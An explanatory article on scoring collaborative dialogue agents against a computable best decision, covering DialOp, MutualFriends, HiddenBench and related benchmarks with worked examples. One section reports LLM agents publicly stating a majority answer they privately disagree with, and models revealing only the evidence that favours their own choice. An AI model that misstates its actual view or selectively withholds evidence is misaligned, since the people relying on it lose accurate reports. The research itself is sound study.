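# Scoring collaborative dialogue agents against a computable best decision

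## How a conversation is scored by its decision

A collaborative dialogue agent is a program that talks with a person or another program to complete a shared task, such as planning a trip or dividing up work. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Researchers can evaluate an agent by asking people how they liked the conversation, by comparing the agent's sentences with ones humans wrote in the same situation, or by checking how good the final decision was. The last method needs a standard for comparison, which a program can supply for some tasks by searching all the decisions open to the agents and finding the best one.

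Scoring a conversation by its decision is an older idea than LLMs. In *Discourse and Deliberation* (Walker, 1994), two programs negotiate how to furnish a two-room house, and each piece of furniture is worth a known number of points. *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (Lin, Tomlin et al., 2023) gave this kind of task its present name. In a *decision-oriented dialogue*, agents with different information must talk to reach a joint decision, and they share a reward for its quality. The paper's software, DialOp, contains three such tasks: assigning reviewers to papers, planning an itinerary and mediating between travellers. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) tested newer models on designing menus and allocating tasks.

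### A game with three reviewers

An invented game, much simpler than any of these, shows how the scoring works. Two conference organisers, agent 1 and agent 2, must match three reviewers with three papers, one reviewer to a paper. Each reviewer has a fit for each paper, from 0 to 100.

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Ben | 85 | 20 | 10 |
| Cy | 40 | 70 | 60 |

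Agent 1 sees Ana's row and Cy's row. Agent 2 sees Ben's row and one other cell, Cy's 70 on paper 2. The *utility* of a decision is the number that the task's reward function assigns to it. Here, it is the sum of the matching's three fits, and both agents receive the same utility.

The *optimal decision* is the permitted decision with the highest utility. Here it assigns Ana to paper 2, Ben to paper 1 and Cy to paper 3, for a total of 225. Ana fits paper 1 best, but she loses only 10 points by moving to paper 2, whereas Ben is nearly useless on any paper but paper 1.

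Neither agent can see this alone. To choose without talking, an agent has to fill in the cells it can't see, and a reasonable value is 50, the middle of the scale. (Lin and colleagues use the same value when they work out what a player could achieve alone.) There are only six possible matchings, so it is easy to list what each agent would expect from each one.

| Papers for Ana, Ben, Cy | True utility | Agent 1's estimate | Agent 2's estimate |
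| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 170 | 200 | 120 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 170 | 210 | 130 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 225 | 190 | 185 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 130 | 170 | 110 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 165 | 130 | 205 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 70 | 100 | 120 |

Agent 1 picks the matching that it values at 210 but that is actually worth 170. Agent 2 picks the one that it values at 205 but that is actually worth 165.

Now suppose agent 2 sends one message: "Ben is far better on paper 1." Agent 1's own plan put Ben on paper 3 and scored 160 for Ana and Cy. Agent 1 can work out that if Ben takes paper 1 instead, the best score for the other two is 140, with Ana on paper 2 and Cy on paper 3. The change therefore raises the total if Ben's fit for paper 1 beats his fit for paper 3 by more than 20 points, and "far better" is enough for agent 1 to conclude that it does. (The true difference is 75.) Agent 1 proposes the optimal matching, agent 2 accepts,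 and the total rises from 170 to 225 without either agent stating a score.

A message from agent 1 to agent 2 would have worked equally well. If agent 1 says that Ana is very badly suited to paper 3, agent 2 lowers its estimate of its favourite matching from 205 to 165, and the optimum, at 185, becomes its first choice.

Many true messages would not have led to a better plan. If agent 2 had reported only that Ben scores 20 on paper 2, agent 1 would have learned something new about Ben but kept its original plan. If agent 2 had reported only Ben's 10 on paper 3, agent 1 would have switched to a different matching that is also worth 170. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a benchmark for agents that question people, which separates information about the state of the world from information about the decision and includes hidden items that provide only the first kind. An agent that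 asks about everything it doesn't know can therefore waste questions on items that don't affect the decision.

*Pooled knowledge* is what the agents would know if they merged all their private information. In the invented game it covers all nine cells, so the best decision based on it is also the actual best decision. That need not be true in DialOp's reviewer game, where neither agent can see some cells. Lin and colleagues compute the best matching there using an expected value for each missing cell.

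The best score possible with pooled knowledge also helps show whether a game is worth using. If one agent could do nearly as well alone, a high score would be little evidence of a good conversation. Lin and colleagues keep a randomly generated reviewer game only if the optimum on pooled knowledge is at least 1.25 times what either player would score alone. The invented game passes, since 225 is 1.32 times 170.

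### From points to a score

A utility of 170 means little by itself. Another table of fits might have an optimum of 280, or of 180, and averaging raw points over many games would mostly measure which games happened to be generous. Hence the *normalised score*, which rescales utility so that games become comparable. Two versions are in use. One divides the utility of the decision by the utility of the optimum:

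$$\text{share of the optimum} = \frac{u}{u_{\text{best}}}$$

The other places the decision on a line from the worst permitted decision to the best:

$$\text{position between worst and best} = \frac{u - u_{\text{worst}}}{u_{\text{best}} - u_{\text{worst}}}$$

Agent 1's solo choice scores 170/225, or 0.76, as a share of the optimum. On a scale from the worst decision (0) to the best (1), it scores (170 − 70)/(225 − 70), or 0.65.

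| Decision | Utility | Share of the optimum | Position between worst and best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal matching | 225 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agent 1 alone | 170 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Agent 2 alone | 165 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Random matching, on average | 155 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Worst matching | 70 | 0.31 | 0.00 |

The row for the random matching gives a baseline for reading published results. An agent that picked one of the six matchings at random would average 0.69, so a score of 0.76 is only slightly better than chance. For this reason, Lin and colleagues show the average score of a random proposal beside the scores of their players. They use the share of the optimum for reviewers and the position between worst and best for itineraries and flights, while Wang and colleagues use the share of the optimum throughout. Researchers have reason to argue about this choice, because it can change how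 large a gap looks.

### What such a benchmark needs

Every benchmark of this type needs the four parts of the invented game: split information, a fixed set of possible decisions, a known utility function and a way to compute the optimum. Wang and colleagues write the first three as a tuple $(s, O_1, \dots, O_n, \mathcal{D}, R)$, where $s$ is the true state of the world, which no agent observes in full; $O_1$ to $O_n$ are the $n$ agents' partial observations; $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of decisions; and $R(s, d)$ is the reward for decision $d$ in state $s$. In the reviewer game, $s$ is the full table of fits and $\mathcal{D}$ is the list of six matchings. A solver, a program for optimisation problems, finds the $d$ with the highest $R(s, d)$.

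The conversation can change only what the agents know and what they choose. It doesn't change $s$, so Ben's fit for paper 1 is 85 both before and after.

Because the set of decisions is fixed, the agents must finish with something a program can read. In DialOp they chat freely, but proposals, acceptances and rejections are formal messages, and the game ends when everyone accepts a full proposal. Wang and colleagues allow at most six rounds. An agent may propose something outside the set, such as assigning Ana to two papers at once. Wang and colleagues give such decisions zero reward and report the proportion of valid decisions separately. Readers need that proportion to tell whether a low average reward comes from poor choices or impossible ones.

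The utility function is easy to know for an invented table but hard to know for a real person, whose taste in restaurants nobody has written down as a formula. Lin and colleagues therefore generated the preferences themselves and gave them to human players, who acted as users with those preferences. The optimum can often be computed even when there are many possible decisions. Six matchings fit in a table, and a computer can check all 40,320 ways to match eight reviewers with eight papers. For larger problems with a linear objective, standard integer programming methods find the best decision without listing the rest. But the problem must have that structure, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that many real decisions may not, from choosing a gift to making a life choice.

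People can play all the roles, a person can talk to a model, or models can play all the roles, which is called *self-play*. Wang and colleagues evaluate only in self-play. Lin and colleagues use all three arrangements, and turned to self-play partly because human trials were expensive and participants found the model frustrating. In self-play, a model has to be a competent partner as well as a competent assistant, so a bad score may be due to its performance in either role.

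### The older measures

Dialogue research had two standard measures before this, and both remain in use. The *success rate* is the proportion of conversations in which the system did what the user wanted. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) give the usual rule for MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 human conversations about trains, hotels, restaurants and the like, in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*: the last venue or train offered must satisfy the user's constraints, and the system must have mentioned every detail the user asked for. *Word overlap* compares the system's reply with the reply a human gave at the same point, usually by BLEU, a formula from machine translation that counts shared words and short runs of words. *Empowering LLMs in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2025) still scored an LLM system by adding BLEU to an average of two such success measures.

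A success rate counts each conversation as either a success or a failure. In the reviewer game, matchings worth 170 and 70 both count as failures if success means finding the optimum, and both count as successes if it means that every paper has a reviewer. Lin and colleagues contrast this with utility, which is "graded" and so measures how far a pair fell short. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) reports both the average score and the fraction of conversations that reach an optimal solution. A pair that always settled for 170 would average 0.76 of the optimum but have a success rate of zero on that second measure.

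Word overlap is a worse measure. "Ben is far better on paper 2" differs from agent 2's useful message by a single character but would leave the agents at 170, while "give him the first one, he's weak elsewhere" shares almost no words with it and would lead to 225. The problem also appears in real conversations. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared word-overlap scores with human ratings of the same replies. On Twitter conversations, the best BLEU variant had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the ratings, and on technical support chats no variant had a correlation distinguishable from zero. The ratings from two groups of human judges correlated at about 0.95 with each other.

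### Three views of what to score

So scoring a decision against a computable optimum is clearly better than measuring word overlap, and more fine-grained than a success rate. But *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that checking only the end state of a conversation overlooks its efficiency and the quality of the interaction. A graded score for the final decision overlooks them too, and researchers take three views of what to do about this.

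On one view, only the decision should count, because any talk that matters should affect it. Wang and colleagues score this way. Their main results are the normalised reward and the proportion of valid decisions, whatever the agents said to reach them.

Another view is that the score should be the value of the decision minus a penalty for talking. Walker takes the points for the furniture and subtracts a penalty for every message, inference and step of memory retrieval by both agents. The formal objective in Lin and colleagues also subtracts a *communication cost* for the time or effort that messages take, but their reported scores measure only the decision, and they show dialogue length separately. *MASBench* (2026) instead reports performance per 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that LLMs read and write. Suppose the agents in the reviewer game read out all ten cells they can see, one per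 message, and lose 6 points for each message. Their decision is worth 225 points, but they keep 165, which is less than agent 1 would have earned by saying nothing.

The remaining view is that the conversation should be scored too. Schlangen (2019), in *Grounded Agreement Games*, proposes games in which players have an explicit second goal of reaching mutual understanding about whether they have completed the task. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents on simulated phone calls, bases half the score on the task and half on the quality of the call. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, use a program to check whether the agreed plan works and an LLM judge to check whether the conversation supports it. Such a check could be useful in the reviewer game, where two agents who completely misunderstood each other and picked a matching at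 random would still choose the best one, and get a perfect score for the decision, one time in six.

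## Games with one right answer

In the notation of the previous section, the simplest reward function $R(s, d)$ is 1 if $d$ is a right decision and 0 if it isn't. The program then needs only an answer key, not a solver, and the average utility over many games is the success rate. Researchers first built games of this kind for pairs of people, and they now score groups of LLMs the same way.

### Finding the same thing

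Potts (2012), in *Goal-Driven Answers in the Cards Dialogue Corpus*, uses an early example in which two players move around a maze with playing cards on the floor, each seeing only the cards nearby. Together they must collect six consecutive cards of one suit. Each can hold only three cards and has a limited number of moves, so they have to chat about what they have found and which suit to collect. A pair either completes a run or doesn't, but several runs may be possible, so "one right answer" is slightly too strong for this game. He, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, put the corpus at about 1,300 dialogues and noted that nobody had yet built a full dialogue system for it. The game has no simple chance level because players make a long series of moves instead of one choice from a list.

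He and colleagues built their own game, MutualFriends. It is a *reference game*, in which players must identify the same object although each sees something different. Each player has a private list of 5 to 12 friends, with three or four attributes per friend, such as name, school, employer and hobby. Exactly one friend is on both lists. The players chat, and either can select a friend at any point. They succeed when both have selected the mutual friend. Human pairs had five minutes, and each player could select only once every ten seconds, to discourage guessing. The researchers collected 11,157 dialogues this way, of which 9,041 succeeded.

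They then tested three programs. One followed hand-written rules. The other two were small neural networks trained on the human dialogues: DynoNet, which updated its representation of the friends list after every message, and StanoNet, which didn't. The results are from 2017, well before LLMs.

| Players | Success with a copy of itself | Successes per selection | Names, schools etc. mentioned | Success with a human partner |
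| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 82% | 0.38 | 6.1 | 89% |
| Rules | 90% | 0.29 | 9.9 | 88% |
| StanoNet | 78% | 0.18 | 7.1 | 76% |
| DynoNet | 96% | 0.25 | 5.2 | 87% |

(For humans, the first column covers human pairs in the original dialogues and the last covers human pairs in the later test.)

DynoNet's 96% success rate was higher than the human rate, but isn't good evidence that it played better than people. Human games usually failed because someone left the chat early, which a program doesn't do. DynoNet also guessed more. It made about 3.8 selections per game, compared with 2.2 for people (calculated by dividing the success rate by the successes per selection). A successful game needs at least two selections, one by each player. This is why He and colleagues still describe humans as the best players.

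Players can often succeed in this game by guessing repeatedly. Suppose two players never exchange a word and each selects a random friend every ten seconds. If each has five friends, both select the mutual friend in one round out of 25 on average. Five minutes allow 30 rounds, so they would succeed at least once with probability $1 - (24/25)^{30}$, or 71%. With 12 friends each, the probability drops to 19%. The ten-second rule therefore discourages guessing much less in small games than in large ones.

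The game has since moved to LLMs. In *BEDA* (2025), two LLM agents play it for at most 20 turns.

Players of MutualFriends can describe what they see using the names of schools and employers. *A Natural Language Corpus of Common Grounding under Continuous and Partially-Observable Context* (Udagawa and Aizawa, 2019) introduces OneCommon, a game without such names. Each player sees seven dots of different sizes and shades of grey. The two views have four, five or six dots in common, and both players must select the same dot. They have to describe patterns, such as a large pale dot with two small dark ones below it, and work out whether their partner sees the same pattern. The corpus has 6,760 dialogues. Two players picking at random would select the same dot 8% of the time with four shared dots and 12% of the time with six.

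### When the shared evidence misleads

Players in reference games know from the start that they see different things, but groups in real life often don't realize this about themselves. Social psychologists have studied this problem since the 1980s with the *hidden-profile task*, a group choice whose right answer members can find only by combining evidence they hold privately. The evidence they all share points to a wrong answer, so a group that discusses only shared evidence will quickly agree on that answer.

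*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turned this design into HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks. In one task, four community leaders must decide where to evacuate a village. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where the hotels are stocked, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers. North Hill looks like the worst choice because they also all know that it has only a school without much privacy and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it, though there is also a driveway.

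Each leader also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading to the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. No leader could work this out from one private fact.

An LLM plays each leader, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs. Each agent votes before the discussion, then they take turns sending messages of one or two sentences for several rounds, and each votes again. The main score is the proportion of agents whose final vote is right, averaged over ten sessions per task. Li and colleagues compare this score with that of a *centralised baseline*, a single model given all the agents' information at once, with no dialogue.

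| Players | Before discussion | After discussion | With full information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 LLMs, all tasks | 8% to 22% | 30.1% on average | 80.7% on average |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best of them | 22% | 67% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 1% | 23% | 73% |
| Human groups, same three tasks | 13% | 39% | 60% |

Most of the benchmark consists of generated tasks with at least three options, so random votes on them would be right at most a third of the time. Before discussion, the models scored far below chance because the shared facts had misled them. Discussion raised their average only to slightly below a third, but this near-chance result doesn't mean they voted randomly.

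People also failed, though less badly. In the human comparison, 96 participants in groups of four had 15 minutes to chat, and each earned a dollar for a right answer and another if the whole group was right. They gained slightly more from discussion than GPT-4.1 did, but they started out less accurate when they had all the facts. With only three tasks and 24 groups, the comparison is limited evidence.

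The 30% average does not describe current LLMs, because the models in this comparison, which go up to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, are now old. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang et al., 2026) ran the same 65 tasks with eight rounds of discussion and reported scores of 67.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and 71.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Adding an instruction to consider what the other agents might know, lack or believe raised the scores to 75.3% and 79.2%. Small and fast models from 2026 therefore do about as well as the best model of 2025, and somewhat better with the added instruction.

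To find out what the older models were doing wrong, Li and colleagues made agents disclose everything they knew in the first round. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 4% to 93% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17% to 98%. The agents could evidently reason over the facts once they had them, but they hadn't been sharing them. Weak models often simply agreed with each other and moved on, whereas better ones remarked that a fact was new to them and asked for more. The size of the improvement is less certain than the final accuracy, because the starting figures are oddly low. By comparison, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55% after ordinary discussion on the full benchmark.

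Longer discussions didn't reliably help. On three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 11% with five rounds to 23% with fifteen, then fell to 13% with twenty. An instruction to share all information raised accuracy to 47%, still well below the 73% that the model reached with full information. Adding a light structure to the discussion helped more. GPT-4.1 reached 80% on the 18 tasks when agents had to spend two rounds each giving one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the current favourite. Discussion helped larger groups less, with a gain of 35 percentage points for three agents and under one point for seven, although only five tasks had seven agents.

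### Withheld dissent and split questions

An agent in a hidden-profile task can withhold opinions as well as facts. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, study withheld opinions with a task whose answer anyone can check by counting. Five agents on a hiring panel choose between two candidates, and the better candidate is the one with more positive findings. The briefing that all five read contains three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. An ordinary panellist also holds two private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, and so sees four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger. If all five are ordinary panellists, their pooled knowledge is eleven findings for the stronger candidate and eight for the weaker.

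The researchers can also give some panellists enough findings to solve the task alone, which fixes how many start out right. In each of three rounds, an agent publishes a recommendation and may reveal one finding. A separate query asks for the agent's answer in private. Comparing the public and private answers gives three rates:

- $c$, how often an agent that privately disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway;
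- $a$, how often an agent that does so also switches its private answer;
- $\gamma$, the net rate at which agents that see disagreement move towards the right answer.

Suppose that nearly everyone is wrong and only a few agents are right. In Mansuri and colleagues' model, each round multiplies the share of agents that are right by

$$1 - ca + (1 - c)\gamma$$

The term $ca$ is the loss from agents that give in and then come to believe what they said. The term $(1-c)\gamma$ is the gain from agents that speak up and change minds. The correct minority grows only if the gain is larger, which means that $c$ has to be below a critical rate:

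$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

For example, when $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, the critical rate is 0.55, so a group could recover from a wrong start if its members hid their disagreement 40% of the time, but not if they hid it 70% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine LLMs. The further a group's withholding rate was above its critical rate, the less it tended to gain from discussion, both on the hiring task and on HiddenBench. Forcing four of the LLMs to state the majority's answer every time almost eliminated the gain, which is better evidence of a causal effect than the correlation. Mansuri and colleagues' model has no way for a newly revealed fact to change anyone's mind, which is the main purpose of discussion on a hidden-profile task, and it underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong start.

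*MASBench* also splits evidence, but without a misleading majority. It takes 300 questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that need facts from more than one text, and divides the evidence for each between two agents. The answer is a word or phrase instead of a choice from a list, and the score is *word-level F1*, the harmonic mean of the share of words in the agents' answer that are in the reference answer and the share of words in the reference answer that the agents gave. Guessing would score close to zero. The best overall result was 59.2 out of 100, by Qwen-Plus using a format with separate message types for requests, evidence and answers.

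F1 gives partial credit, but crudely. Like BLEU, it rewards words shared with the reference answer, not a decision that would have been nearly as good. If the reference answer is "North Hill school", the answer "North Hill" scores 0.80, which seems fair, but "West Hill school" scores 0.67 even though it names a different place.

### What the answer key buys, and what it costs

When a game has a single right answer, nobody has to judge the conversation, so the score doesn't depend on a human rater's mood or on which LLM does the judging. The designer also doesn't have to choose weights. In an itinerary task, the designer must decide how many points a short walk is worth compared with a good restaurant, and a different choice could change the best itinerary. MutualFriends needs no weights because only one friend is on both lists.

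HiddenBench's answer key is less reliable. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks along with their answers, and Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose the designated answer at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% with only some of them. These checks make it likely that the answer follows from the evidence, but they use the same model that wrote the task. Another model could have all the facts, reach a different but reasonable conclusion and be marked wrong. The filter also guarantees that GPT-4.1 scores much higher with full information than with partial information, but it doesn't guarantee that discussion will fail to close that gap.

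Even with a secure answer key, researchers must decide how to combine several votes into one score. Suppose North Hill is correct, and the four community leaders' final votes are two for North Hill, one for East Town and one for West City. Under Li and colleagues' main rule, the group scores 0.5. Under their alternative rule, which requires more than half the votes, it scores 0. Under Mansuri and colleagues' rule, which takes the most common answer and counts a tie as wrong, it scores 1. On the same 65 tasks, *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) takes the group's answer to be the first one on which all agents agree, or the final majority if they never do. Chance levels also differ, since four agents voting at random among three options would average 33% under the first rule, 11% under the second and 26% under the third. HiddenBench scores from different papers are therefore not directly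 comparable.

Right-or-wrong scores also count luck as success, and how much this matters depends on the number of options.

| Task | What players choose from | Success by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MutualFriends | 5 to 12 friends each, one shared | 0.7% to 4% per attempt |
| OneCommon | 7 dots each, 4 to 6 shared | 8% to 12% |
| HiddenBench, generated tasks | At least 3 options | At most 33% per vote |
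| Mansuri and colleagues' hiring panel | 2 candidates | 50% |
| *MASBench* questions | Any word or phrase | Close to 0 |

The standard correction for guessing assumes that players know the answer in a proportion $k$ of games and otherwise guess with a chance $g$ of being right. Their success rate is then $k + (1-k)g$, which can be solved for $k$. A group that succeeds in 60% of two-option games would know the answer in only 20% of them. But in a hidden-profile task, players who don't know the answer are following misleading evidence rather than guessing. The formula gives a negative $k$ for the 30.1% average on HiddenBench, with one in three as the chance level. The score before discussion is a better baseline for such tasks.

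A success rate gives no credit for near misses. A pair in MutualFriends that rules out ten of twelve friends and then picks the wrong one of the remaining two scores zero, the same as a pair that exchanged no useful information. HiddenBench's main rule does give partial credit, but the credit depends on how many agents were right, not on how close the group came to the answer. A graded utility wouldn't help in MutualFriends, because every friend but one is the wrong person.

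Finally, agents can reach similar success rates through very different exchanges of information. With human partners, the rule-based program in MutualFriends succeeded 88% of the time and DynoNet 87%. Yet the partners rated DynoNet more cooperative, at 3.8 out of 5 against 3.5, and their biggest complaint about the rule-based program was that it didn't listen. In self-play, the rule-based program mentioned almost twice as many names, schools and other details as DynoNet. In *MASBench*, the structured message format raised Qwen-Plus's score only from 55.8 to 59.2, while the average length of the agents' messages per question fell from 382 tokens to 161.

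Mansuri and colleagues measure the exchange directly. Their *pooling rate* is the proportion of rounds in which the group shares enough evidence to determine the right answer, and their *utilisation rate* is the proportion of those rounds in which the group gets it right. Accuracy is roughly the product of the two, so a group that pools enough evidence 80% of the time and uses it well half the time would score about 40%, as would a group with those numbers reversed. Among the models tested, GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence but often failed to use it. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, used evidence well but tended to reveal only the findings that supported their own choice.

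## The case for scoring the final decision

Most everyday decisions have no single right answer. A day out can go well, badly or anywhere in between, and a conference can still run with a few poorly matched reviewers. Lin and colleagues built three tasks of this kind into DialOp. Their formal objective also subtracts a penalty for communication, but the tasks are a strong argument for scoring the decision alone.

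### The problem as a graph

Lin and colleagues describe the state of the world as a weighted graph, $W = (V, E, w)$, where $V$ is a set of points (vertices), $E$ is a set of lines between them (edges), and $w$ gives a number (a weight) to every vertex and edge. A decision $W'$ is a part of this graph that obeys the rules of the task. When the task is to match reviewers with papers, the reviewers and papers are vertices, and the weight of each edge is how well a reviewer fits a paper. The optimal decision in the invented game with Ana, Ben and Cy consists of three edges with weights 80, 85 and 60.

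The utility of a decision is the sum of all the weights in it:

$$R_\theta(W') = \sum_{v \in W'} w(v) + \sum_{e \in W'} w(e)$$

The weights come from features. A vector $\phi$ lists the features of a vertex or an edge as numbers, and a preference vector $\theta$ gives the value of each feature to the user. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results gives the weight:

$$w(v) = \theta^\top \phi(v), \qquad w(e) = \theta^\top \phi(e)$$

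This split is useful because different agents can each know one half. For example, a travel assistant knows the features of a city's sights, and the user knows how much each feature matters.

Suppose a user gives 8 points to a site with live music, 5 to one that suits children and −3 to a touristy one, and subtracts 3 points for every kilometre between sites. The assistant has information on four sites and must choose three.

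| Site | Live music | Good for children | Touristy | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jazz cellar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Park | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Pier café | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Palace | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The palace is 1 km from the cellar, 1 km from the park and 2 km from the café. The cellar is 2 km from both the park and the café, which are 3 km apart. The cellar, the park and the café are the three most attractive sites and are worth 18 points together, but the shortest route through them is 4 km, which deducts 12 points and leaves 6. Replacing the café with the palace lowers the value of the sites to 15 but shortens the route to 2 km, leaving 9 points, which is the optimum. The palace is the least attractive of the four, but it lies between the cellar and the park. Finding the optimum requires both the assistant's map and the user's preferences.

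Each agent $i$ starts with an observation $O_i$ of the world, which may be partial or noisy. Its *policy* $\pi_i$ is the rule by which it chooses the next message $m_t$, given that observation and all the messages so far:

$$\pi_i(m_t \mid O_i, \{m_1, \dots, m_{t-1}\})$$

All the agents know the rules of the task and the form of the reward function, but they lack some of the features, some of the preferences, or both. Once an agent makes a full proposal, the others can only accept or reject it, and a rejection removes it. If a model sends an illegal message, such as a proposal from a player who isn't allowed to make one, the software returns an error message and the model tries again.

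This makes a decision-oriented dialogue a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP, the standard mathematical model of a team whose members act over time, observe different things and share a reward. Actions in such a model usually change the world, as when a robot moves a box. In a dialogue, the actions are messages and formal decisions, which leave $W$ unchanged. Wang and colleagues accept that their tasks would fit the model too, but prefer to describe them as an exchange of information followed by a single joint decision.

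The Dec-POMDP description is still useful because it treats messages as something to plan. An agent gets no immediate reward for asking a question, and the question helps only if it leads to a better decision several messages later. Proposals can work the same way. In the first version of the paper, Lin and colleagues let agents receive a noisy observation of a proposal's reward, so an agent may propose a plan partly to find out what is wrong with it. They also show how to attach a penalty to getting information, by adding another agent that has the information, such as a sensor, and penalizing communication with it.

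Scoring the decision is also more practical, because computing the best decision is an ordinary optimisation problem once $W$ is known. Computing the best possible conversation would mean finding the best policy for every agent at once, which is intractable for all but very small Dec-POMDPs.

### Assigning reviewers

The task called Optimization in the first version and Assignment in the journal version is a larger form of the game with Ana, Ben and Cy. The program draws a random fit between 0 and 100 for each pairing of eight reviewers with eight papers, which makes a table of 64 cells. It shows each cell to each player with probability 0.4, so a player sees about 26 cells on average. On average, about 10 cells are visible to both players, 31 to only one, and 23 to neither.

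The program then hides the scale by multiplying all the values one player sees by a random number between 1 and 10, and all the values the other sees by another. If the multipliers are 2 and 9, one player sees a fit of 90 as 180 and the other sees a fit of 40 as 360, so players who compared these numbers would choose the wrong reviewer. Comparisons within one player's table still work, because multiplying by a constant doesn't change the order of the fits or their ratios. Lin and colleagues wanted players to talk as real organisers do, in phrases such as "X is much better than Y", instead of reading out numbers.

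The rescaling makes it harder to exchange numbers, but players can get around it. If both can see the same cell, they can compare their numbers for it to get the ratio between their scales. They can also rate each fit against the best one in their own table. In a human game that Lin and colleagues print in full, one player reports "4/10 levels of confidence" in two of the reviewers.

That game also shows how players handle cells that neither can see. They quickly assigned the reviewers they were sure of and moved one of them back and forth between two papers while they looked for alternatives. Neither player had a good option for the last three papers, so they agreed to gamble on those. Gambling can be the right choice because an unseen cell is worth 50 on average, which is more than a cell known to be bad.

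The program also applies the filter described earlier, which discards any game whose optimum is less than 1.25 times what either player would score alone. In the remaining games, a player who ignores their partner and proposes their own favourite matching therefore gets at most 80% of the optimum. If a pair scores more than that, either information passed between the players or they were lucky.

The final score is the value of the players' matching divided by the value of the best matching on their pooled knowledge, where each unseen cell counts as 50. Lin and colleagues write that this keeps the score between 0 and 1. That is true only if the program also counts unseen cells as 50 when it values the players' matching. If it used the real numbers, players who chose unseen cells that turned out to be high could score above 1.

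### Planning an itinerary

In Planning, an assistant who knows a city helps a user choose three sites. The city has 39 sites in six categories, including restaurants, museums and parks. For every game, the program shuffles their locations and gives each site five features from a list of 17, such as live music, parking, Wi-Fi or a good view.

It also gives the user ten preferences. Every user has one preference about price and one for less travel. The rest can concern a feature, a particular site, or a type of site that the user wants to visit at least once, such as a museum. The user sees each preference described in words, with one of four strengths from strongly negative to strongly positive, but doesn't see its exact weight. Lin and colleagues left out odd-sounding preferences, such as a wish for places that don't offer takeaway food.

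The assistant can search the sites, for example for restaurants sorted by distance from a museum. Only the assistant can propose an itinerary, in part or in full. The program then scores the proposal and shows only the user the result, broken down by site, travel and budget. The assistant has to infer the score from what the user says next. Lin and colleagues show the user a score because people usually know how they feel about a concrete plan, even if they couldn't have listed all their preferences in advance.

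One of the printed games shows how a good assistant can use this arrangement. The user asked for a concert and wanted to spend less than $40. The assistant found a place with live music for $30, then offered a choice between a distant place to eat that fit the remaining $10 and a closer one that cost $20 and would go slightly over budget. The user picked the distant one, asked for an outdoor attraction for children, and accepted the itinerary once it included a garden. The program needs only the names of the three sites to score this game. The assistant's good explanation of the trade-off can affect the score only by leading to a better choice.

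An itinerary's score is its position on a scale from the worst itinerary to the best. A share of the optimum wouldn't work, because utilities can be negative. In the invented city, the worst itinerary goes from the palace to the café and then to the park. Its sites are worth 12 points, but the 5 km of travel subtracts 15, for a total of −3. The best itinerary totals 9, so the 6-point itinerary with the three most attractive sites scores 0.75.

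### Booking flights for two travellers

In Mediation, two travellers in different cities want to reach the same destination at about the same time, and an assistant has to find a flight for each. The travellers can't talk to each other. The assistant chats with each of them separately and decides whom to talk to and when.

The program first fills a three-day calendar for each traveller. It goes through the half-hour slots between 9 am and 8 pm and, whenever a slot is free, adds an event with probability 0.35. An event lasts half an hour, one hour, two hours or four hours. Events take up roughly two-thirds of the day, so a daytime flight usually clashes with one. Three-quarters of the events go on a work calendar that the assistant can see, and the rest are private. Each event has an importance from 1 to 10, which the assistant can't see.

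Each traveller also has 30 possible flights, which differ in price, departure time and length. The assistant can see all 60. The utility of a pair of flights $v_1$ and $v_2$ has three parts:

$$R_\theta(W') = w(v_1) + w(e_{12}) + w(v_2)$$

Each flight's weight reflects its price and the events the traveller would miss. The weight of the edge between two flights is a penalty of 1 to 10 points for every three hours between their arrivals.

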